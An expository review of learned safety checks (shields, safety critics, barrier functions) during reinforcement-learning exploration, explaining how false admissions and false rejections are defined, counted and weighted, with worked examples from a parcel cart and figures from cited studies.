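# False rejections and false admissions by learned safety checks during reinforcement-learning exploration

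## How a learned safety check works during exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward, that measures how well the task is going. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the total reward.

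In a simple example, a cart carries parcels along a raised platform with an open edge at the far end. Its state is its speed and the number of free cells between it and the edge. At each step it can raise its speed by one, hold it, or brake, which lowers it by one. The cart then rolls forward as many cells as its new speed, and it falls if there are fewer free cells than that. Fast delivery earns a high reward. At the start of training, the agent controlling the cart does not know which actions earn the most, so it has to try some whose results it does not know, which is called exploration. This is dangerous here because an agent that learns only from experience has to go over the edge to learn about it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a general limit on agents that have no model of their environment. Without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids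 a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

A learned safety check is meant to get around that limit. It is a model, trained on data, that admits or rejects each action the agent proposes before the cart carries it out. It can err by admitting an unsafe action (a false admission) or rejecting a safe one (a false rejection). Both errors depend on what "unsafe" means, and researchers define it in several ways, so the same action can be unsafe under one definition and safe under another.

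### One pass through the loop

Suppose the cart is rolling at speed 5 with 20 free cells ahead, and the agent proposes to speed up. The check uses the state and the proposed action to compute a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher the more dangerous the action appears. It rejects the action if the score is at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and a score of 0.7, the check rejects the action and the fallback replaces it, so the cart brakes. If the score were 0.2, the cart would accelerate. In both cases, the agent receives a new state and a reward, learns from them, and proposes its next action.

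Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, write the rule compactly. If s(z, u) is the score of action u in the observed situation z, and τ is the threshold, then

- the robot carries out u when s(z, u) < τ;
- the robot carries out the fallback when s(z, u) ≥ τ.

Some checks score safety instead of danger. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) admits an action when the action's learned safety value is above a threshold. Raising this threshold makes the check stricter, whereas raising the danger threshold τ makes a check more permissive.

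The fallback can be almost anything safer than the rejected action. Sue and colleagues replace the rejected action with the one that has the highest learned safety value. Mootz and colleagues hand control to a backup policy, a fixed routine for getting the system to safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) change the proposed action as little as their safety condition allows.

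Designs also differ in what the agent learns from a rejection. Saunders and colleagues replace the reward for a blocked action with a penalty, which teaches the agent to stop proposing it. Ju and colleagues add a training term that pushes the policy towards actions that need fewer corrections. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, ran the loop on a real, small quadrotor flying through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory. Their agent skips its training step whenever the safety mechanism replaces its action. They worry that penalties, combined with overly cautious assumptions, can discourage an agent from exploring parts of its environment. None of these designs lets the agent observe what the rejected action would have done.

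### Where the risk score comes from

The most direct way to build a safety check is to train it to imitate a person's decisions. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a human watches the agent and blocks any action that looks catastrophic. The system records each state, action and decision, and a neural network learns to predict the decision from the state and action. Once the network predicts well on examples it was not trained on, it takes over from the human.

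A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance or cost of future failure after an action in a given state, so no one has to judge each action. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the estimate as an expected discounted probability of failure, in which a failure k steps away is weighted by γᵏ, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a certain failure scores 0.59 if it is five steps away but only 0.12 if it is twenty steps away, so a threshold of 0.3 would admit an action that leads to the later failure. Sue and colleagues give this discounting as one reason why fixed penalties make safe and doomed states harder to tell apart, and they increase the penalty with the time of the failure to cancel the effect.

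Control theory offers a more structured score. When the cart brakes from speed v, it covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops. Call the number of free cells d. Then the margin

b = d − v(v − 1)/2

is zero or more exactly when the cart can still stop in time. At speed 5 with 20 free cells the margin is 10. Braking keeps it at 10, holding the speed lowers it to 5, and speeding up takes it to −1. Reachability analysis computes the set of states with a non-negative margin by working backwards from failure. Its cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain, and so researchers train networks to approximate the answer.

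A barrier function is a cheaper relative of reachability analysis. It is a function b, positive inside some safe region, together with a condition on every action:

b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α(b(current state)).

α limits how fast the margin may shrink. If α is 20 percent of the current margin, the cart's margin of 10 may fall no lower than 8, so the check rejects holding the speed, even though the cart could still stop afterwards. If α equals the whole margin, the check allows it. A barrier condition can therefore reject a recoverable action even when the function b is exactly right. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) trains a network to learn b, aiming to avoid violations throughout training.

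The remaining approach builds a safe set from confidence bounds. A learned model predicts a range of possible next states, and the check admits an action only if every state in that range is acceptable. Hadjiloizou and colleagues use this approach on a drone. Their model predicts the mean and standard deviation of disturbances over the next few steps, such as air from the rotors bouncing off canyon walls. The check then computes every position the drone could reach if the disturbances stay within three standard deviations of the mean. That range covers 99.7 percent of cases for a normally distributed disturbance in one dimension. Hadjiloizou and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover a person abruptly pushing the drone in flight.

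Real systems combine these methods. Ju and colleagues use a safety critic as their check and train it partly with a barrier-style condition. To allow for uncertainty, they average the more pessimistic members of a group of critics.

### Learned verdicts and proofs

The formula for the cart's braking distance provably holds for every speed and distance, provided that the cart moves as described. A learned check has no such guarantee, because it generalises from its training examples. If a network estimates that the margin after speeding up will be +2 when the true value is −1, it admits the action, and its output does not show that the estimate is wrong.

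Papers on learned checks often contain theorems, but the assumptions behind them may not hold in practice. Sue and colleagues prove that, given the optimal safety function, their check keeps a system that starts in the safe set inside it. Training only approximates that function. They acknowledge that the guarantee lapses for an imperfect one and recommend tuning the threshold to compensate. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove that their method chooses safe actions under certain conditions, one of which is that the true next state always lies within the range their model predicts. The proof relies on the worst prediction in that range, but the algorithm they tested is not exactly the one in the theorem. It uses the average over several models, because the worst case was too cautious and harmed exploration.

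It is sometimes possible to prove something about the trained network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews tools that either find an input on which a network breaks a stated rule or prove that a given region contains no such input. The exact problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so some methods settle for a bound on the probability of an unsafe action. A barrier function that is itself a neural network also needs verifying, so using one does not remove the difficulty. Most of the mature tools examine one decision at a time, and a policy that passes at every step can still fail through small errors that add up over a long run. If the check keeps learning from new data during exploration, a proof about an earlier version of the network does not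 cover the updated one.

### Three definitions of an unsafe action

By the simplest definition, immediate harm, an action is unsafe if failure occurs in the next state. Labels are easy to obtain because one observation settles each case. But a state can satisfy every constraint and still leave no way to avoid breaking one later. For this reason, Schoellig and colleagues say that safety is about staying in certain sets of states over time. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a counterexample with three states. The untrusted controller moves from the starting state to a middle state. The middle state is harmless, so a check that looks one step ahead admits the move, but every controller leads from there to failure. A check that looks further ahead makes the same mistake if the path from the middle state to failure is long enough.

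*Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the idea to conversation. In its hypothetical dialogue, an assistant's advice should include a warning to use a microwave-safe bowl. A safety filter would modify the sentence before the user hears it, because the harm would happen later, outside the conversation.

Horizon labels mark an action as unsafe if failure follows within the next H steps. An early version appears in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm stores a fixed number of the states leading up to it as dangerous examples, and a separate network learns to predict catastrophe within that many steps. Ju and colleagues use similar labels for simulated walking robots, marking whether an episode-ending event follows within H steps and giving less weight to later failures. Horizon labels are attractive because they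 come directly from recorded experience, but choosing H is harder. In Ju and colleagues' tests, longer horizons dealt better with failures that build up slowly, but they also made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious when conditions changed.

A check based on recoverability tests whether failure can still be avoided, instead of using a fixed horizon. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but leads to one whatever actions follow. An action is unsafe if it leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state. A stricter version tests whether one particular fallback policy can avoid failure. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set of a backup policy as the states from which that policy avoids failure for a given time and ends in a region where it can remain safely. For the cart, that region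 is standing still on the platform. Every state in this set is also safe in the broader sense of Thomas and colleagues, but some states outside it may be safe too, because a better fallback might avoid failure from them. Valid learned barriers may also exclude safe states, since *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that the safe region of any valid barrier function lies inside the true safe set.

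Recoverability is harder to define when an action's outcome is random. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) identifies potentially unsafe states by working backwards from the last step. A state is potentially unsafe if every action available in it has a positive probability of leading to a state that is potentially unsafe one step later. An action is safe only if that probability is zero. This definition is so strict that many states would count as potentially unsafe on a platform where the cart's brakes fail once in a million attempts.

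For a check that works with a fallback, defining safety as recoverability under that fallback fits best, because the cart can then leave the recoverable set only through a false admission. If the cart starts in a recoverable state, the check admits only actions that lead to recoverable states, and the fallback takes over otherwise, then the next state is recoverable too, and by induction so is every later one. Mootz and colleagues prove, for systems without randomness, that the fallback keeps the system in recoverable states. From here on, an action is unsafe if failure occurs after it or the fallback can no longer prevent failure, except where a study uses its own definition.

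Human overseers can label actions without defining what makes them unsafe. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, and they deliberately keep the concept informal. In Pong, one of their games, they prohibited moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, although this does no harm in ordinary play. An overseer may apply any of the definitions above, or switch between them over time. If the overseer labels an action wrongly, a check that reproduces the label will also be wrong about the action, even though it matches the label perfectly.

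### Where the definitions disagree

The cart example shows how much the answers can differ. The cart again has speed 5 and 20 free cells, but now there are two possible fallbacks. Hard braking lowers the speed by one at every step. Gentle braking, perhaps used to protect fragile parcels, lowers it by one at every second step, starting with the first. It therefore needs v(v − 1) cells to stop from speed v, twice as many as hard braking. The table classifies the first action of each run over a four-step horizon that includes that action's step.

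| First action and what follows | Immediate harm | Failure within 4 steps | Recoverable by hard braking? | Recoverable by gentle braking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up, then brakes hard: falls on step 6 | safe | safe | no: unsafe | no: unsafe |
| Holds speed, then speeds up three times: falls on step 4 | safe | unsafe | yes: safe | no: unsafe |
| Holds speed, then brakes hard: stops with 5 cells to spare | safe | safe | yes: safe | no: unsafe |

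A check that admits the acceleration in the first row is correct if judged by immediate harm or by the four-step horizon, but it has made a false admission if judged by recoverability, with either fallback. Sue and colleagues describe a car in the same situation, which has not crashed but can no longer stop in time. It is travelling at 80 km/h a metre from the curb. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, it needs about 31 metres to stop.

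A longer horizon would catch the irrecoverable states that a shorter one misses. Thomas and colleagues assume that every irrecoverable state ends in failure within some horizon H*. For a car, they use the time it needs to come to a complete stop. The cart's H* is one less than its top speed. If H is at least as long as H* and counts from the state after the action, the label covers every irrecoverable state. But lengthening the horizon makes the opposite error, false rejection, more frequent.

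The second row shows the opposite error. The cart could still have stopped after holding its speed, but the agent then failed to stop it. A horizon label still marks the first action as unsafe. In the third row, the same action in the same state is labeled "safe" because the agent behaved better afterwards. A check that receives only the state and the proposed action cannot match both labels. At best it can estimate how often failure follows, which depends on the agent's current policy as much as on the action.

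Changing the fallback also changes the labels. Holding the speed is safe with hard braking and unsafe with gentle braking, so a check that admits it is right on one cart and wrong on another that differs only in its brake controller. In the third row, rejecting the action is correct by definition under the gentle fallback, even though the action would have ended well because the agent was about to brake hard by itself. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common source of excess caution. This kind of check tests whether the fallback would succeed, so it may override an agent whose own plan was safe.

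One remedy they review, a method named gatekeeper, searches for the longest stretch of the agent's own plan after which the fallback would still work. In the cart example, switching to gentle braking right after the first step would fail, because the cart needs 20 cells to stop and has 15. After two more steps of the agent's hard braking, the cart has speed 3 and 8 free cells. Gentle braking then needs 6 cells, so the plan passes. The method needs a forecast of what the agent will do next, which is harder to get when the agent explores partly at random.

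Some failures are caused by errors made long before them. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if changing course just before it is enough to prevent it. They chose only such cases for their experiments, so their overseer needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive error can occur hundreds of frames earlier. Ju and colleagues mention a shorter delay in legged robots, where a slight scuff of the foot leads to a fall several steps later. With a short horizon, the last few actions before the fall are labeled unsafe and the scuff is labeled safe.

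Long delays also make it harder to teach caution through rewards. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty C has to be, paid at every step after a failure, for unsafe actions always to have lower value than safe ones:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty just above 0.11 suffices if failure follows within 10 steps. If it can take 500 steps, the penalty has to exceed 151.

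Once a system is past recovery, every action is unsafe, and the check's verdicts no longer affect whether the system fails. Counting the verdicts from those last steps can make a check look good at catching unsafe actions, even though the error that mattered was a single admission much earlier. Mootz and colleagues avoid this by applying their target for the check only to actions proposed from recoverable states.

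## The two errors and their rates

A proposed action is either safe or unsafe, and the check either admits it or rejects it, so there are four possible results. Suppose the agent that controls the cart proposes 100,000 actions during training, of which 1,000 are unsafe. The check admits 20 of the unsafe actions and rejects 9,900 of the safe ones.

| | Check admits | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
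| Unsafe action | 20 (false admissions) | 980 | 1,000 |
| Safe action | 89,100 | 9,900 (false rejections) | 99,000 |
| Total | 89,120 | 10,880 | 100,000 |

Three rates are enough to rebuild the whole table for a given number of proposals:

- the unsafe share of proposals, u = unsafe proposals / all proposals = 1,000 / 100,000 = 1 percent;
- the false admission rate, A = unsafe proposals admitted / unsafe proposals = 20 / 1,000 = 2 percent;
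- the false rejection rate, R = safe proposals rejected / safe proposals = 9,900 / 99,000 = 10 percent.

The value of u depends on what the agent proposes, while A and R describe how the check handles those proposals. The table assumes that every proposal is known to be safe or unsafe. In real training, R is hard to measure because nobody sees what a rejected action would have done.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, equals 1 − uA − (1 − u)R, which is 90.08 percent here. A check that admits everything would score 99 percent, because it would misjudge only the 1,000 unsafe actions. When unsafe proposals are this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on R. Preventing all 20 false admissions would raise it to 90.10 percent, whereas halving the false rejections would raise it to 95.03 percent. Accuracy gives both errors the same weight, which designers seldom want.

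### Shares of the truth and shares of the verdicts

A is the share of unsafe actions that the check admits, and R is the share of safe actions that it rejects. Errors can also be measured as a share of the check's rejections or admissions. Of the 10,880 rejected actions, 9,900 were safe, so about 91 percent of the rejections were mistakes, even though the check rejected only a tenth of the safe actions. Of the 89,120 admitted actions, 20 were unsafe, or roughly one in 4,500.

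The shares that start from the verdict depend on u as well as on the check:

- share of admissions that are unsafe = uA / (uA + (1 − u)(1 − R));
- share of rejections that are safe = (1 − u)R / ((1 − u)R + u(1 − A)).

The next table keeps A at 2 percent and R at 10 percent and changes only the agent's proposals.

| Unsafe share of proposals (u) | Admissions that were unsafe | Rejections that were safe | Accuracy |
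|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.2 percent | 9.3 percent | 94.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.022 percent | 91.0 percent | 90.1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.0022 percent | 99.0 percent | 90.0 percent |

An agent that learns to avoid danger moves down this table. Its admitted actions look safer and safer, and the check's rejections look more and more foolish, although the check has not changed at all. (A and R can drift during training too, which is a separate problem.)

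Another weakness of the share of rejected actions that were safe is that it does not reflect how often the check rejects actions. A check that rejects only one action, and does so wrongly, scores 100 percent. The check in the example has a lower score, 91 percent, but it blocks 9,900 safe actions instead of one.

A "false safe rate" or "false unsafe rate" therefore means little until its denominator is clear. If the denominator is everything predicted safe, the false safe rate is the share of admissions that are unsafe, which can be a hundred times smaller than A.

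### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

The term "false positive" can refer to either error, because a "positive" is whatever the classifier is built to detect. If the check detects danger, a positive is an alarm, and a false positive is a safe action that the check blocked. If it predicts that an action is safe, a positive is a pass, and a false positive is an unsafe action that the check allowed. A drop in the false positive rate therefore helps productivity under the first convention and safety under the second.

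*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the second convention. Its method, FOCAL, learns a policy only from a fixed set of recorded data. FOCAL's safety critic estimates the worst future violation after an action and classes the action as feasible or infeasible. The paper's false positive rate is the share of unsafe steps that the critic classed as feasible, which corresponds to A. Its false negative rate is the share of safe steps that the critic classed as infeasible, which corresponds to R. The paper also reports precision, the share of feasible verdicts that were correct, and one minus precision is the share of admissions that were unsafe.

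These three figures are enough to recover u. If q is the share of admissions that were unsafe, then

u / (1 − u) = (q / (1 − q)) × ((1 − R) / A).

The last two columns below come from this formula and the ones above. The other figures are from Keswani and colleagues.

| Task | Steps | A | R | Admissions that were unsafe | u (approximate) | Rejections that were safe (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
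| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.6% | 13.5% | 74% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 3.0% | 16% | 56% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 10.3% | 26% | 53% |
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On DroneRun, a reader who saw only the critic's precision of 94.4 percent would probably think it worked well, but it passed a quarter of the unsafe steps. No violation occurred in the last two tasks, so there were no unsafe steps and A is undefined because its denominator is zero. Precision in those tasks is 100 percent, but the critic had no unsafe steps to misjudge.

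Keswani and colleagues' rates cover only the actions that FOCAL executes, a restriction that matters for exploration. At each step FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that the critic classes as infeasible, and executes the one with the highest estimated reward among the rest. The discarded candidates are not scored. Some executed actions had also been classed as infeasible, and the rates count these as rejections. Their outcomes are visible, which makes R easier to measure, but a check that really blocks actions would have stopped them from being executed.

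The labels also depend on the policy's later actions, as the cart's horizon labels did, because a step is labeled unsafe if any cost occurs at that step or later in the episode. Finally, the study tests how well a critic trained on recorded data judges policies that have already finished training. It does not test exploration, in which the agent would keep proposing actions unlike those in the data.

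Two other papers avoid the words "positive" and "negative", which makes their terms longer but much harder to misread. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses "false safe" and "false unsafe". *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "Unsafe Pass Rate" for the share of harmful actions that pass its gate, and "safe-proceed recall" for the share of safe actions that pass, which is 1 − R.

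| What the check did | Name if "positive" means dangerous | Name if "positive" means safe | Plainer name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted an unsafe action | false negative | false positive | false safe, unsafe pass |
| Rejected a safe action | false positive | false negative | false unsafe |

### Proposals, steps, episodes and volume

Even when the errors are clearly named, two studies can count different things, because one may count proposals and the other environment steps. In the example, each of the 100,000 proposals gets one verdict. If the fallback is braking, every proposal also takes up one step, so the two counts agree. If the fallback is a new proposal, the agent may need several before the check admits one, and the 100,000 proposals would produce only 89,120 steps. The gap is small here but grows with the rejection rate. A check that rejects nine out of ten proposals averages ten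 proposals per step.

Counting by episode, meaning one run from start to finish, changes the picture more. An average proposal ends in a false admission with probability uA, which is 0.02 percent in the example. Over an episode of T proposals, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − uA)^T,

provided that the errors are independent. With 1,000 proposals per episode this comes to about 18 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, since the agent tends to return to the same places and the check tends to make the same mistake there. All 20 false admissions might fall in two episodes out of a hundred, or they might fall in twenty. The rate per proposal is the same in either case.

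Hindsight labels make the steps of an episode even more correlated. Under the FOCAL labels, one violation at the end of a 200-step episode makes all 200 steps unsafe. A few bad episodes can therefore supply hundreds of unsafe steps, and a rate based on them is much less certain than one based on the same number of independent steps.

Some researchers measure errors as a share of the state space rather than of actions or episodes. They compare the learned check's classification with a computed one at every point on a grid of states. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, did this for a simulated robot that drives at a constant half a metre per second and can only turn slowly. The grid covered the robot's position and heading, and a numerical reachability calculation determined which states were safe. He trained one network with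 an ordinary squared error and another with extra weight near the boundary of the safe set, where a small error can change the classification. The extra weight cut the unsafe states predicted safe from 2.0 to 1.6 percent of all grid states.

That percentage is a share of all states, including the safe ones, so it must be divided by the unsafe share of the grid to get A. If a fifth of the grid were unsafe, 1.6 percent of all states would mean that the network passed 8 percent of the unsafe ones. If half the grid were unsafe, it would be 3.2 percent. The relative improvement, one fifth fewer false-safe states, is the same with any of these denominators, because the same states are unsafe for both networks.

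A grid also gives equal weight to states the robot visits constantly and states it never visits. An agent that learns to take corners tightly spends much of its time near the boundary, where errors are most likely, so the error rate per proposal may well be higher than the rate per volume. The measured rates also depend on the choice of test maps. Derajić made eight rotated or mirrored variants of each map before splitting the data, so variants of one map could land in both training and validation. He says the validation figures measure how well the network recovers the boundary on such variants, not how well it handles unfamiliar scenes. He tested unfamiliar scenes separately by driving the robot in a different building.

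### Errors of the check and violations in the environment

The check's verdicts are only one cause of violations in the environment. The expected number of false admissions in N proposals is N × u × A, where u is the share of proposals that are unsafe and A is the share of unsafe proposals that the check admits. If the agent explored more boldly and u rose from 1 to 10 percent while A stayed at 2 percent, the expected number of false admissions in 100,000 proposals would rise from 20 to 200. Someone who counted only crashes might blame the check for an increase caused by the agent's behaviour.

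A false admission does not always lead to a violation. The cart with the gentle fallback, for instance, still stopped safely after holding its speed, because the agent itself braked hard. The cart can also fall even when the check correctly rejects an unsafe action, if the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed or the cart was past recovery before the check finished.

The overview by Wang and colleagues shows that the two can be only loosely connected. It compares several safety certificates, which are functions whose sign indicates whether a system can stay safe from a given state. The first test uses a small simulated car on a race track, a system simple enough that its true safe set can be calculated numerically. The same driving controller ran 100 trials with each certificate, while a filter corrected its commands. The table gives the error rates over states, the share of trials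 without a collision, and the number of gates along the track that the car passed in its collision-free trials.

| Certificate | False safe | False unsafe | Collision-free trials | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact safe set | – | – | 100% | 80.05 |
| High-order barrier | 25.51% | 12.88% | 68% | 38.65 |
| Backstepping barrier | 8.52% | 14.08% | 86% | 61.45 |
| Backup-controller barrier | 2.35% | 7.22% | 73% | 86.90 |
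| Physics-informed network | 0.00% | 0.21% | 99.6% | 88.00 |
| Neural barrier | 0.00% | 36.83% | 100% | 90.46 |
| Reinforcement-learning reachability | 1.45% | 5.89% | 99% | 85.02 |
| The same, with track-relative inputs | 0.22% | 5.76% | 100% | 86.04 |

As expected, the certificates with almost no false-safe states had almost no collisions. At intermediate rates, however, a lower false-safe rate did not always mean fewer collisions. The backup-controller barrier had a false-safe rate of 2.35 percent, against 8.52 percent for the backstepping barrier, but nearly twice as many collisions. One likely reason is that, besides the certificate's sign, the filter uses how quickly its value changes as the car moves, which the two error rates do not measure. The car also visits only part of the state space, where the certificate's error rates may differ from the average.

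The false unsafe rate is an even worse predictor of lost performance. The neural barrier had by far the highest rate, 36.83 percent, yet its car passed more gates than any other, including the one with the exact safe set. Wang and colleagues describe false-unsafe errors as conservatism that may degrade performance, but here they apparently did not. Excluding safe states lowers performance only if useful actions lead to them, and perhaps much of the wrongly excluded region was irrelevant to racing.

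### How a gate with no measured errors can still leave harm

Wang and colleagues' study of software agents most clearly separates the check's errors from the final outcome. The agents are built on language models and act on facts remembered from earlier sessions, such as a delivery address stored sixty days ago. Before an agent takes an action that would change something, a gate identifies the facts the action relies on, decides whether to verify any of them, and then allows or declines the action. The agents do not learn by reinforcement during the test, but the same way of counting errors applies to any check.

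The main test used 640 cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tasks such as sending a message or changing the Wi-Fi setting, and repeated them three times with different random verification outcomes. In the measured decisions, the gate admitted no harmful actions and rejected no safe ones, so A and R were both zero. Yet 45 of the 640 episodes (7.03 percent) ended in harm.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of denominator. In 40 of the 640 cases, the agent's first proposal was the wrong action or served the wrong intention. The gate measures exclude these cases and use the other 600, because the gate is meant to test the facts behind an action, and those facts can all be correct even when the action is a mistake. The harm figure includes all 640. A policy that lets every action through caused harm in 400 of the 600 cases and 440 of the 640, so all 40 excluded cases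 led to harm when nothing was blocked.

Even if all 40 ended in harm with the gate in place, they would account for only 40 of the 45 harmful episodes, so at least five must be among the other 600. The measures of the gate cover only how it handles the agent's first proposal, until it sends the agent back to replan. A quarter of all episodes included such replanning. On these definitions, the remaining harm must come from something the agent did later in the episode.

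Harm over whole episodes also changed with the agent. With two other language models, each with its own calibrated gate, it was 5.63 percent and 15.78 percent, although the measured gate harm was again zero. Users evidently can't infer much from zero gate harm about how much harm to expect from the whole system.

In a second environment, AppWorld, a single rate again mixes errors with outcomes. Wang and colleagues report that 15.79 percent of harmful candidates passed the gate there, and that gate harm was 7.89 percent. Both figures count the same 15 cases, the first as a share of the 95 harmful candidates and the second as a share of all 190 candidates that the gate could be judged on. These cases must be only the admissions that went on to cause harm, leaving out those that happened to end well, because the policy that lets everything through scores just 37.89 percent on the first measure.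 If that measure were A, the policy would score 100 percent by definition.

### What total cost and runs of violations add

Many studies of safe exploration have no safety check to evaluate and report only violations. The environment assigns a cost, often 1, to every step on which the agent breaks a constraint. Researchers then add up the cost over an episode, or divide the total cost of training by the number of steps to get the cost rate. Unlike a count of false admissions, these measures reflect how long violations last, but they also count one mistake many times. At a cost of 1 per step, a single false admission that puts a robot inside a forbidden zone for 30 steps adds 30 to the total, the same as 30 separate one-step mistakes.

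*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that separates these cases. For each episode, it divides the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost by the length of the episode. It then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages over the batches, though the paper's experiments average only the worst tenth. In the paper's illustration, two agents try to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. Their total costs are similar, but one agent's longest run inside the circle is 8 steps and the other's is 3. In episodes of 50 steps, these would score 0.16 and 0.06.

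In the hardest version of the circle task, the measure separates two algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, that had the same cost rate of 0.11. CPO's score fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.31 in the second and 0.20 in the last, so its violations became shorter. WCSAC's violations stayed long, with scores of 0.56, 0.57 and 0.50. If anything, the comparison overstates CPO's scores relative to WCSAC's, because CPO collects ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and the highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value. After training, however, WCSAC's final policy was safer, with an average cost of 0.01 per episode against 8.28 for CPO's, which was above the limit of 5. The safety of a final policy is therefore a poor indication of the violations that occurred during its training. These results are averages over only three training runs.

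Short runs can also mislead. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, scored just 0.19 in the last two thirds of training, about the best of the five, but had the highest cost rate, 0.21. It had stopped exploring and was driving straight through the forbidden zone to the target in every episode, so its runs were short because the direct route was short. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the measure together with the cost per episode, which for this agent was stuck at 9, well above the limit.

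## Combining the two errors into one score

In 100,000 proposals, the check in the running example made 20 false admissions and 9,900 false rejections. Another check might make 100 false admissions but only 990 false rejections. To decide which is better, a designer has to say how much each kind of error matters, usually by giving each kind a weight and adding up the weighted errors.

Let c_A be the cost of one false admission and c_R the cost of one false rejection. With the unsafe share of proposals u, the false admission rate A and the false rejection rate R, the expected cost per proposal is

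c_A·u·A + c_R·(1 − u)·R.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this formula to compare classifiers for tasks such as fraud detection. If a false rejection has a weight of 1 and a false admission has a weight of 99, the check in the example scores 99 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.119 per proposal. Five sixths of that score comes from false rejections, because they are much more common than false admissions.

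Accuracy, which weights both errors equally, remains popular. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

### What the two costs include

Suppose that braking delays the cart by one minute, whether or not the rejected action was safe, and that every admitted unsafe action causes a fall that delays it by 100 minutes.

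| | Safe action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Check admits | 0 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Check rejects | 1 minute | 1 minute |

A false rejection loses one minute more than the correct decision, so c_R is 1. A false admission loses 99 minutes more, because correctly rejecting the action would also have lost a minute, so c_A is 99. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that the best decisions stay the same if the designer multiplies every entry in the cost matrix by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. Only the ratio of c_A to c_R affects the choice.

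Elkan also warns against measuring the entries in a cost table from different baselines. His example is a public dataset of loan applicants, whose table lists a cost to the bank of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash either way, so the two entries should be equal.

The expected-cost formula has a similar gap because it counts only errors, so correct rejections add nothing to the score. This doesn't matter when comparing two checks on the same proposals, but it can mislead when the agents differ. With a perfect check, an agent that makes unsafe proposals half the time has an expected cost of zero, the same as an agent that makes none, even though the first agent's cart brakes at half of its proposals.

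### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Suppose the check knows the probability p that a proposed action is unsafe. Admitting the action has an expected cost of p·c_A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_R. Rejecting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)·c_R ≤ p·c_A, or p ≥ c_R / (c_A + c_R).

If a false admission is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the check should reject any action with more than a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, even one that is 98 percent likely to be safe. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.1 percent if a false admission is 999 times as bad.

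The unsafe share u does not appear in this threshold because p, if it is calibrated, already reflects how common unsafe actions are. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequencies, so that one in a hundred proposals scored at 1 percent is unsafe.

Many risk scores are not calibrated. For example, a safety critic that discounts later failures understates their probability. Ordinary estimation errors matter most when the threshold is low. If the true probability of failure is 4 percent but the check estimates 0.8 percent, it admits the action at an expected loss of 3.96, compared with 0.96 for rejecting it. An error of the same size around a threshold of 50 percent would make little difference.

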